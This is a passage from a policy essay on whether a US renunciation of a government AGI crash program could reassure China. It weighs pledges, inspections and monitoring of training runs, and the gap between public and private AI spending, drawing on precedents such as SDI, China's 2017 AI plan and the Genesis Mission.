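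They consider diplomacy useful in support of other measures but too weak on its own, and they also think appointing restrained officials would be weak by itself. They think any one of the near-term measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough. The last two measures in the table are much more speculative, and they think Washington is very unlikely to accept those measures today and are not sure that it should.

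Much depends on the details of the proposals about Congress. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required presidents to consult Congress about "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Loopholes for covert action could also leave most members of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

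The most interesting proposal for making a renunciation credible is to put American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Like Quek's refundable cost, this would give Washington a material reason to keep its word without relying on voters to punish a broken promise. The size of the prize is again a problem, because losing chips worth a fortune today might seem trivial to a country on the verge of dominating the world. Patell and Guest speculate that the United States could pledge things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

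They also consider automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centers if the United States strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous if it cut power to the data centers during a crisis.

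### The case for a bare pledge

A president could make a bare pledge tomorrow not to pursue a crash program, while weapons that refuse to attack could not be ready that soon. The pledge might help even if Beijing hardly believed it at first.

A pledge not to start a crash program would give Americans something to hold their government to. A budget official who noticed an unexplained order for a hundred thousand chips could point to the president's words, and a senator could ask the secretary of defense under oath whether the promise still held. For this to work, the pledge has to be specific. Nobody could enforce a promise not to "race", but if the promise were not to fund a government training run above a stated size, the senator could ask a yes-or-no question about whether it had been kept.

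For a pledge to work, people also have to be able to find out if it is broken. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive work through Special Access Programs, and the secretary of defense can waive normal reporting for some of them, so that only a few senior members and staff of certain congressional committees are told. A pledge would not restrain such a program unless one of those few people acted. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding these waivers for programs derived from AI. That rule would make the pledge much more useful to insiders, but the government would have to give up some secrecy.

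A pledge could also help people in Beijing who want to wait. The Chinese conference participant who complained that American talk of dominance made it hard to argue for guardrails would presumably have an easier time after a renunciation. If the leadership is divided, a rise in confidence from 60 to 67 percent might be enough to decide the matter.

Hardliners would probably be harder to reassure. Yoder and Haynes studied benign players in situations where cooperating was the sensible choice. When their partner cooperated, players who had also cooperated raised their trust by about 25 percentage points, while those who had defected raised theirs by only 19. The defectors were also worse at guessing what kind of player they faced. An American pledge might therefore please Chinese moderates but give them little to help persuade hardliners.

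Moderates may not need the pledge for now. Delaney observes that skepticism about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Someone who doubts that the Americans can build superintelligence has a reason to wait even without trusting them. If AI progress removed those doubts, the pledge would become more important, but Beijing would also demand more proof.

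Finally, a pledge makes it more embarrassing for a government to be caught breaking it. In Fearon's terms, the pledge ties the president's hands, because breaking it would risk blame at home. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving China, especially if the deception had made the country stronger. But they cite a 2025 survey experiment by M. Takei, which concluded that fear of reputational costs can make assurances credible.

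The timing of a secret program's discovery probably matters more than how voters feel about promises. If a newspaper exposed the program in its first year, the United States would still need allies, trade and Chinese cooperation, and could lose some of each. If the program was exposed only after it had succeeded, other countries might have no way to punish the United States. A bare pledge is therefore a better safeguard against a slow program that many people know about than against a small one that succeeds quickly.

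Financial markets could make even a verbal renunciation costly. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders who want to cooperate can sometimes reveal this by saying so, provided that companies under strong competitive pressure make costly changes because they expect cooperation. If a renunciation led investors to pull billions of dollars out of companies hoping for government AGI contracts, a president who secretly continued the program would have damaged the industry it needed. But if share prices barely moved, Beijing would have good reason to conclude that American investors did not believe the president.

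## The view that a renunciation would be dismissed as cover

A Chinese official who heard an American president renounce a crash program could doubt the promise for four reasons. A government that planned to break the promise would gain the most from making it. A later president could drop it. A secret project might escape notice. And American companies could go on building AGI even if the government ran no program of its own.

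These grounds are independent, so if the American government answers one, the others remain. Suppose that after a pledge that required real sacrifice, Beijing sees an 80 percent chance that the American government sincerely intends to hold back. Beijing also sees a 25 percent chance that a successor will reverse the policy and a 30 percent chance that private companies will build the feared system anyway. The chance of real American restraint is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 42 percent, well short of the two thirds that Beijing needed in the earlier trust dilemma. This calculation leaves out secrecy, which affects whether Beijing finds out in time that restraint has failed.

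### When a promise lowers trust

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato makes the general case for disbelief. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions, because neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behavior is a reliable guide. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief drawn from the article, argues that the two countries face a security dilemma because neither can be sure that the other is peaceful. In a later book, Rosato adds that states routinely lack the information that would convince them a rival means no harm. If he is right, a promise is very weak evidence of a state's intentions, since even years of good conduct would not be conclusive.

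Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who both think that states can sometimes reveal peaceful aims, were among the four scholars who responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Rosato's claim is also about confidence, and a government may not need to be confident to hold back. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, an 11 percent chance that the rival will also hold back is enough. Rosato's skepticism matters much more if being left behind would be ruinous, because the threshold can then rise to 86 percent.

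A promise can also leave a rival more suspicious than before. The earlier calculation for a free pledge assumed that sincere governments would make it somewhat more often than insincere ones, but insincere governments could be the more likely to make it. A sincere government might hesitate because it doubts that it can control its companies or fears that the other side will take advantage. A government planning a secret program has neither worry, because it does not intend to keep the promise, and it badly wants its rival to relax.

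Suppose Beijing again starts with 40 percent confidence that Washington prefers mutual restraint, but sincere governments make the pledge 50 percent of the time and insincere ones 80 percent. Out of 100 governments, 20 of the 40 sincere ones and 48 of the 60 insincere ones make the pledge. Sincere governments make 20 of the 68 pledges, so Beijing's confidence falls to 29 percent. If both kinds of government pledge equally often, Beijing's confidence stays at 40 percent.

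| How often governments pledge | Beijing's confidence after a pledge | Beijing's confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere 80%, insincere 60% | 47% | 25% |
| Both 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Sincere 50%, insincere 80% | 29% | 63% |

In the bottom row, Washington would reassure Beijing more by keeping quiet. Insincere governments that understood this would stop making the promise, and the two rates would converge until Beijing could learn nothing from the promise. So a promise is unlikely to lower trust for long, unless insincere governments keep misjudging how their rival will react or are addressing another audience, such as voters or allies.

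It could still do damage in the meantime. If Beijing started at 75 percent and treated that figure as the chance of American restraint, it would hold back as long as the president said nothing. The pledge in the bottom row would lower the figure to 65 percent, just under two thirds, and Beijing would race.

### A promise that a successor can drop

Even if Beijing fully believed a president's renunciation, that president could not guarantee that the next one would honor it. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a speech, but states leave treaties too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how states abandoned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks cites as a model for AI inspections. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process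 of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

### Inspections that help the other side

A state can address fears of a hidden program by letting its rival inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that enough monitoring would let each side catch cheating at once and respond, so neither would have to trust the other. It explains that states often refuse such monitoring because inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to make one side's conduct visible enough to reassure the other without making that side much easier to defeat, and sometimes no amount of access does both.

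Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can cheat at a cost *k*, with a chance *λ* of success. If it fails, the other state catches it with probability *τ*. Success would leave it better off by *G* than if its rival had caught and punished it, while the deal as a whole is worth *S* more to the two states than its collapse. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

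(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the most a state could expect to lose by cheating. The state loses the reward for complying if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because success makes the new weapon obvious. The right side is what the state can expect to gain.

For example, let *λ* be 0.1, *k* be 1 and *S* be 20. If success is worth 100, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 39 percent. If success is worth 200, the chance must be at least 94 percent. If it is worth 300, even perfect detection is not enough. Superintelligence might be worth an enormous amount to a cheat, which would make a promise harder to sustain, but a race to build it might also be extremely damaging, which would raise the value of the deal. If *S* is 60, a 43 percent chance of detection is enough even when success is worth 300. Katzke and Futerman use this kind of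 reasoning when they say that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

Inspections would raise *τ*, but they would also expose the state that accepts them. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries never became sure that Iraq's weapons programs had ended, and their doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared a stronger Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could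 count without inspections.

The Iraqi case is a reason to doubt that refusing inspections proves bad faith. An American government that had sincerely renounced a crash program might still refuse Chinese inspectors, because someone who has studied a data center's power and cooling systems also knows how to disable it, and under MAIM China might want to do so.

In *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies this work to AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain threshold of computation before starting it. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for records of chips, network traffic and the training work. Those records could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which facilities do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes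 its research.

Better technology would not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make compliance easier to check but can also make espionage more effective, which makes openness riskier. Daley thinks this problem could reinforce itself. A government that fears what a rival's AI might infer from its records will hand over fewer of them. The rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access, and opponents of the agreement on both sides can cite those doubts as proof that it can never be verified.

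Governments have failed to settle such disputes before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year avoided the need for intrusive inspections by not banning underground tests.

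### Could a rival tell a state program from a business?

An American president could keep a promise not to run a crash program, and China could still face the equivalent of one. Private companies are already spending on a scale that governments usually reach only in wartime, so a rival might see little difference between an American government that was secretly racing and one that was merely letting its companies race.

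The closest thing to a declared American program is the Genesis Mission, which the White House describes as an effort to use AI for science. More than 15 agencies are contributing research awards, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to both EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) and *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald.

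| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ceiling in a Senate draft for Genesis work at three Energy Department offices, fiscal 2027 | about $0.47 billion |
| Contributions to Genesis from companies | $2.5 billion |
| Federal commitments to Genesis | more than $5 billion |
| A year of a program on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo (Chessen and Martell's estimate) | about $100 billion |
| Forecast 2026 capital spending by the four companies | $720–740 billion |

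The federal commitments amount to less than 1 percent of what the four companies expect to invest. Those companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, about $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). At that rate, they spend as much as the government's Genesis money in two days. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, about as much as the whole federal commitment, because of delays in getting capacity from other firms.

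The comparison is rough because capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and because agencies may take several years to spend what they have committed. But the gap is so large that correcting for both would not close it.

A much bigger government program could also be hard to spot. A program costing $100 billion a year would spend $25 billion a quarter, which is less than the increase of about $38 billion in the four companies' quarterly spending between the second and third quarters of 2026, by Fitzgerald's figures. If Washington paid for a crash program through those companies, an observer who counted only buildings and chips might mistake it for ordinary commercial growth. Michael Kuiken had a similar arrangement in mind when he proposed the congressional commission's program, which he wanted to run through contracts with AI companies.

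Congress's refusal to fund a White House request is some evidence that no crash program is under way. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that the director of Genesis complained that a lack of money was limiting it. A government in a hurry would probably have fought harder for the money. A suspicious rival could object that funding for a secret program would not appear in the public budget. Only someone who already suspected such a program would find support in the remark by the Energy Department's chief of staff about the funding Genesis needs, "It's a bigger number than you can see." FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the remark was about future years.

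Washington's dealings with the companies would add to the suspicion. Companies have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support of this kind, so federal scientists will be using commercial systems. CoinGeek reports that in mid-2026 Trump signed an order letting companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a new model before release. The stated reason is to look for dangers, and a review is very different from a research program. Still, an analyst in Beijing would notice that American officials may be able to examine a powerful new model weeks before anybody in China can.

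Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is also the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the force after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies. The force's main known task is to write a report. It is not a research laboratory, though Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says it will work with AI companies, among others. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." A Chinese official who knew only Clayton's job, the force's name and that sentence could understandably think that the crash program had begun.

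Americans would have similar doubts about a Chinese renunciation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." OpenAI named the Party as the rival, though its competitors in China are companies. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and spy agencies. A company's lobbying and a politician's speech are weak evidence of how closely any particular Chinese firm works with the state. But Chinese military researchers saw the AlphaGo program as an extension of American power, and if American officials see Chinese companies the same way, a promise from Beijing that left DeepSeek and Alibaba free to pursue AGI would not impress them.

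Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They concede that military and civilian AI are generally hard to separate, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out. It would need the largest data centers, full of recognizable AI chips, and nobody would depend on its product until it was finished. A government could protect its other secrets fairly easily, for instance by keeping the computers that train such a system away from those that run military AI.

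They take their two tests from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023): how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widespread. Missile silos are easy to inspect by both tests, while biotechnology is hard because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

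Daley puts a large AI training cluster somewhere in between. It is hard to hide because it is big, gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of power. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs, sometimes in the same week. Katzke and Futerman's separate site would avoid this mix of uses, but only if governments and companies chose to build that way.

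Their claim also concerns a different distinction. They argue that outsiders could tell superintelligence from ordinary AI, but a rival that hears a promise not to run a *state* program has to tell a government project from a company's. Size doesn't help with that, because companies own the enormous data centers that are supposed to reveal the project. A suspiciously large training run would be evidence of a violation, whoever owned the machines, if nobody in the United States were allowed to build superintelligence, but it might be innocent if only the government had promised to abstain.

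Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that their expectation could prove wrong if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. An inspector who watched only for enormous training runs would miss these gains.

### What would answer each doubt

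Washington can ease doubts about its sincerity by making sacrifices that a cheat would rarely accept, which in the earlier calculation raised Beijing's confidence from 40 to 80 percent. Monitoring can help even more, because Coe and Vaynman argue that China need not worry about American intentions if it can catch cheating early. A promise is also more believable if cheating would bring little advantage. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If a secret lead would disappear that quickly, an insincere government has less reason to make a false promise. This would not reassure people who expect superintelligence to arrive in a sudden jump.

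To address the fear of a hidden program, Daley recommends what he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment and the people who run it would report whether a data center had kept to the limit and as little else as possible, and the inspected country could check what they had recorded and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown that this works against a determined state. He also wants both countries to test monitoring tools before they negotiate, so that they argue about measured error rates rather than every evasion someone can imagine. Scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, hoping that one would catch a cheat that another missed. Any of these would have to work while training was still under way. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run only after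 the developer had finished and copied the model, China would learn of the broken promise too late to do much about it.

The president could deal with the companies by promising that nobody in the United States will train a system above a stated size without declaring it, or that nobody will train one at all, instead of promising that the government will not run a crash program. In the agreement Daley imagines, national law would bind laboratories, cloud providers and the owners of large computing clusters, and require them to keep records that they could not secretly alter. China would then not need to know whether a data center worked for the Pentagon or for advertisers. But Congress would probably have to pass a law, the companies would fight it, and the present administration is hostile to anything that might slow them down. A rival would also most want to believe a renunciation from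 a country that was ahead and thought its lead could become permanent, but Daley doubts that such a country would accept the monitoring.

None of these measures prevents a later American government from changing its mind. Inspectors would report that a new president had expelled them, but neither their report nor an earlier sacrifice would stop him. At most, Washington can give rivals time by making a new program slow to start and easy to see. It has little time to give while the companies keep building, because a president could start a program with data centers that already exist. The five largest spenders invest $2.5 billion a day, so in 40 days they invest as much as a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would in a year.

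Katzke and Futerman's best reply is that a later president would have no reason to break the promise. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, every year of compliance would make both more confident. But a future American government might prefer to race alone, and it would see a trusting China as an opportunity. Beijing could not rule out such a government, because the voters who might elect it would not have decided yet.

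## Do rivals react to what is announced or to what is built?

A rival that reacts to announcements would change its plans soon after hearing one, while a rival that reacts only to capabilities would wait until the other country tests a weapon, releases a powerful model or cuts off a supply. No government appears to have announced an AGI crash program under that name, so the closest evidence comes from other large technology programs and from milder announcements about AI. These cases are easy to misread because a government may present an old project as its answer to a new threat, or respond in secret while publicly denying it.

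### Moscow and the Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a research program to find ways of destroying Soviet nuclear missiles before they reached American soil. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as "Star Wars." The Soviet side is unusually well documented because the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry, are in an American archive. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to compare what Soviet leaders said with what they did.

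The Soviets immediately condemned the program, saying a shield would take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. This was a reasonable inference. American intelligence analysts drew a similar one about Soviet missile defenses, reasoning that a shield that could not stop an all-out attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first.

In private, Soviet officials did little about SDI for two years. The commission that oversaw weapons development scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none was connected with Reagan's plan. Moscow did propose a treaty against space weapons that August and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued an earlier campaign. The delay was partly because Washington did not formally set up SDI until 1984 and nobody could tell how big it would be. Soviet experts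 were also skeptical. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The large response came on July 15, 1985, almost 28 months after the speech. The leadership approved two research programs, one for missile defenses on the ground (D-20) and one for defenses and anti-satellite weapons in space (SK-1000). Very little of the package was new, though on paper it rivaled SDI. Its space laser, Skif, dated from 1976. The missile industry also put the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher under SK-1000, which Podvig thinks was probably done to secure funding. The decision called for enough research by 1995 to make a shield possible if one became necessary, but it did not commit the country to deploying anything.

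Reagan's announcement therefore changed who won the arguments in Moscow more than what Soviet engineers were doing. The defense industry could now cite an American program when it asked for money, while officials who thought missile defenses were dangerous had no plan of their own to offer. Podvig concludes that SDI mainly emboldened people who saw security as confrontation. The Chinese conference participant who complained about American talk of AI dominance feared a similar effect in Beijing.

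The Soviet Union responded much faster to an actual weapon than to a speech. In November 1984 the United States carried out its second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter plane. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar missile for its MiG-31, which Podvig considers a direct response. Soviet planning had presumably begun before the second test, since the first was in January, but the response still took only months, compared with more than two years for the speech.

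Moscow then found that it could counter SDI without copying it. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on missile defense at their summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. By July 1987 it had detailed plans for missiles that burned out sooner, rotated so that lasers would heat them less, or carried better decoys. Engineers studied a version of the Soviet Union's heaviest missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the Americans eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Most of these ideas used proven technology and were relatively cheap. With these options available, Soviet leaders felt able to negotiate cuts in nuclear weapons without first stopping SDI.

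Skif had by now become an embarrassment to Soviet leaders, and they canceled the weapons experiments planned for its first test flight. In May 1987 a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which Podvig thinks spared them a diplomatic setback. Work on the project stopped within months.

Podvig finds no evidence that the Soviet response to SDI added substantially to military spending, and he thinks SDI made arms control harder. Some Americans instead credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to negotiate, or with bankrupting it. If they are right, SDI is a good precedent for the claim that a show of resolve can make a rival give up. But SDI did not discourage Moscow from investing in missiles. The United States never built the shield, yet a gliding warhead intended to evade it flew in 1990 and again in 2004, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

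Both sides of the dispute over announcements can cite this history. For two years the Soviet government protested loudly in public and did almost nothing, which supports the view that announcements do little harm. But its eventual response included new weapons aimed at a shield that did not exist, which supports the view that announcements provoke rivals. How far this history applies to AGI depends mostly on how long a rival can wait and what a countermeasure costs. Soviet leaders had advice that they could safely wait until about 2000, and their engineers found cheap ways to defeat a shield. A Chinese government that expected superintelligence within three years could not wait 28 months to respond, and the cheapest countermeasure anyone has proposed is sabotage.

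Outsiders could not have worked out from Soviet public statements what Soviet leaders privately believed. At a Moscow news conference in December 1985, officials said the country did not plan its own "Star Wars" research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. Their government had approved such research five months earlier. Officials also had a reason to sound alarmed. *Threat and opportunity*, a master's thesis on Soviet reactions from 1983 to 1985, argues that Moscow saw SDI as a real danger but also as a chance to frighten Western Europeans and pull them away from the United States. Everything Chinese officials have said about American AI calls for the same caution, and no Chinese equivalent of the Kataev papers is available to check it against.

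### The American alarm over China's 2017 plan

The clearest case of Americans reacting to a Chinese announcement is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council published in 2017 with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon made use of it. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, appearing before the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The next year, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

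In 2021 a government commission on AI and national security, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and that Washington tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, five years after China published its plan.

In between, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which showed what large language models could do. Some of the officials behind the controls had also worried about advanced AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Schmidt's commission itself cited more than the plan, writing that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It's therefore hard to say how much of the response was to the plan and how much was to what Chinese companies could already do.

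As in Moscow, the announcement mattered most to people who could now quote a foreign government in support of what they already wanted. But the eventual harm to China was serious. If the plan contributed even a little to the chip controls, Beijing made a damaging mistake by publishing it, even though it set an industrial target and contained no threats. Advocates of an American crash program could miss such an effect if they look only at the first year or two after an announcement.

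### What Chinese readers made of the American announcements

The first American announcement in the recent series was the congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program, published on November 19, 2024, in a long report that also covered many other disputes with China. Price (2024), in *Opening Statement of Reva Price, Vice Chair*, introduced the report by describing China's ambitions as a persistent challenge to the United States and its allies. It is unclear whether any Chinese official responded to the AGI proposal specifically. A general complaint about the report would be weak evidence of a reaction to the proposal, since Beijing had many other reasons to object.

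Chinese researchers did respond to Stargate, a privately financed plan for giant American data centers that its backers announced at the White House two months later. Li and Yang (2025), in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a study of the challenge to China, say Stargate is meant to speed up AGI research and so secure American technological dominance. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the science ministry commissioned the project behind their paper. They describe Stargate as combining the strength of government, companies and research institutes, so they do not sharply distinguish a business venture from a state program.

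Their recommendations are much less dramatic than their diagnosis. They want China to spend more on research, overcome its main technical bottlenecks, use AI in more industries, attract talented people from abroad and help write international rules. Under the provocation argument, a rival would begin roughly this way, with more money and effort. But the list also resembles what China was already doing, and the summary of their proposals contains no crash program for AGI.

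Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. His order called the contest over AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reports. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. The government would train AI on federal research data and use it to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order's six priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, but not AGI.

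Experts at Fudan University in Shanghai took the comparison seriously. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) call Genesis a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, and see in it America's "sense of urgency and strategic ambition." Their concern is that the United States will combine its data, computing power and talent into a better research system. The American rhetoric made the program seem larger to them, but they expect it to reshape technological competition and do not mention a threat to China's military or its survival.

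Two months before Genesis, Xiao (2025) wrote in *Behind America's New AI Policy* that Trump, like Biden, meant to keep America's lead and win the global competition. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, an article on the new stage of the AI contest, likewise found that national security drove American policy and that sanctions were becoming more systematic, but they still saw considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and on preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. These scholars already thought Washington was competing hard, so Genesis could not have surprised them much. This partly supports the view that one more announcement does little harm. It also means that any important change in Chinese opinion may have built up over years of statements and sanctions, in which case a before-and-after comparison would not find it.

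The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 has the most alarming name of the three, but the least substance. India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its members as Jay Clayton, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the government's personnel office, among others. Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence."

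*Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covered the announcement in one neutral sentence in English. Its brevity doesn't show how officials took the news, since an intelligence agency would not publish its assessment on a newswire. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao criticized the new vocabulary in a Chinese policy journal, arguing that renaming AI would not solve its economic problems. He wrote that productivity gains were still concentrated among software developers and data center operators, and that the models were still confined to repetitive work that people can put into explicit rules. A Chinese official who shared his opinion would not be worried by a task force.

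### A science network that was already under way

One Chinese action did seem to follow directly from Genesis. On December 23, 2025, a month after Trump's order, China launched an AI system for scientific research on its national supercomputing network. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, says in its headline that the system was meant "to take on Donald Trump's Genesis Mission." The Montenegrin news site Mondo relayed the story and said the network itself had gone into operation that day.

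The dates make it impossible for China to have built the network in response.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | China's science ministry announces a network to link the country's supercomputers by the end of 2025, and construction begins |
| April 2024 | The network opens in Tianjin |
| August 2025 | Beijing's "AI+" initiative calls for AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches Genesis |
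| December 23, 2025 | China launches an AI agent on the existing network |
| April 2026 | A cluster of 60,000 processors for scientific AI begins work in Zhengzhou |

China Daily's *Nation to build up supercomputing capacities* (2023) gives the original deadline, and China Daily's *China launches national supercomputing network to boost digital economy* confirms when construction began. The December launch was of a piece of software, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025). A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into steps, books computing time, runs the simulations and writes a report. The developers say it does in about an hour what used to take a day.

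Genesis could still have affected when China launched the agent or how loudly officials promoted it, but the launch is weak evidence of either because it came eight days before a deadline set in 2023. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that Genesis sped up the launch. He would put the chance of a launch by the end of the year at 90 percent if it did, and might still put it at 60 percent if it didn't, because of the deadline. Seeing the launch should raise his estimate only from 50 to 60 percent.

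The South China Morning Post's article also describes Genesis as Washington's answer to the "AI+" initiative. By the article's account, then, each government had answered the other within a few months. Which government a reader blames for starting the exchange depends on whether they begin with "AI+" in August or Genesis in November.

The Zhengzhou cluster is a somewhat better candidate for a response to Genesis, because it came later and China was expanding quickly, but it belongs to the network planned in 2023. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) calls it the country's largest facility dedicated to scientific AI. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) stresses that China managed the expansion without American chips. The Chinese government could not rely on buying American processors, so it had a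 reason to build with its own regardless of what Trump announced.

### Golden Dome and a change of vocabulary

Chinese officials sometimes react to American announcements immediately. On May 20, 2025, Trump said he had chosen a design for Golden Dome, a missile defense shield, with an initial $25 billion still in a bill before Congress. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry urged Washington to abandon the plan, saying it had "strong offensive implications" and would fuel an arms race, according to CBS News' *China says Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defense plan increases risk* (2025).

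The response came quickly partly because China and Russia had already denounced the project in a joint statement earlier that month. China was also already expanding its missile forces and nuclear arsenal, so the announcement produced a press statement and no visible change of course. Russia had recently said that the shield would give it an incentive to build up its weapons in space, but the day after Trump's announcement the Kremlin took a milder tone, calling the plan largely a "sovereign matter" for the United States. The shield was the same, so the change of tone may have had more to do with Russia's relations with Trump.

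Trump announced in September 2026 that his administration would call AI "super intelligence". After his summit with Xi Jinping, he claimed that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. It said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", in the wording of *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and that all parties could build on the latest developments to seek consensus. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival might go to war to prevent superintelligence, but Trump had changed only the terminology, and Chinese diplomats treated the announcement that way.

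The contrast fits the view that Beijing cares about weapons and ignores words, but other factors could also explain it. The ministry spoke just after a summit had produced an agreement on AI, so it had a reason to be polite. Golden Dome also came with a design and a budget, which the renaming lacked.

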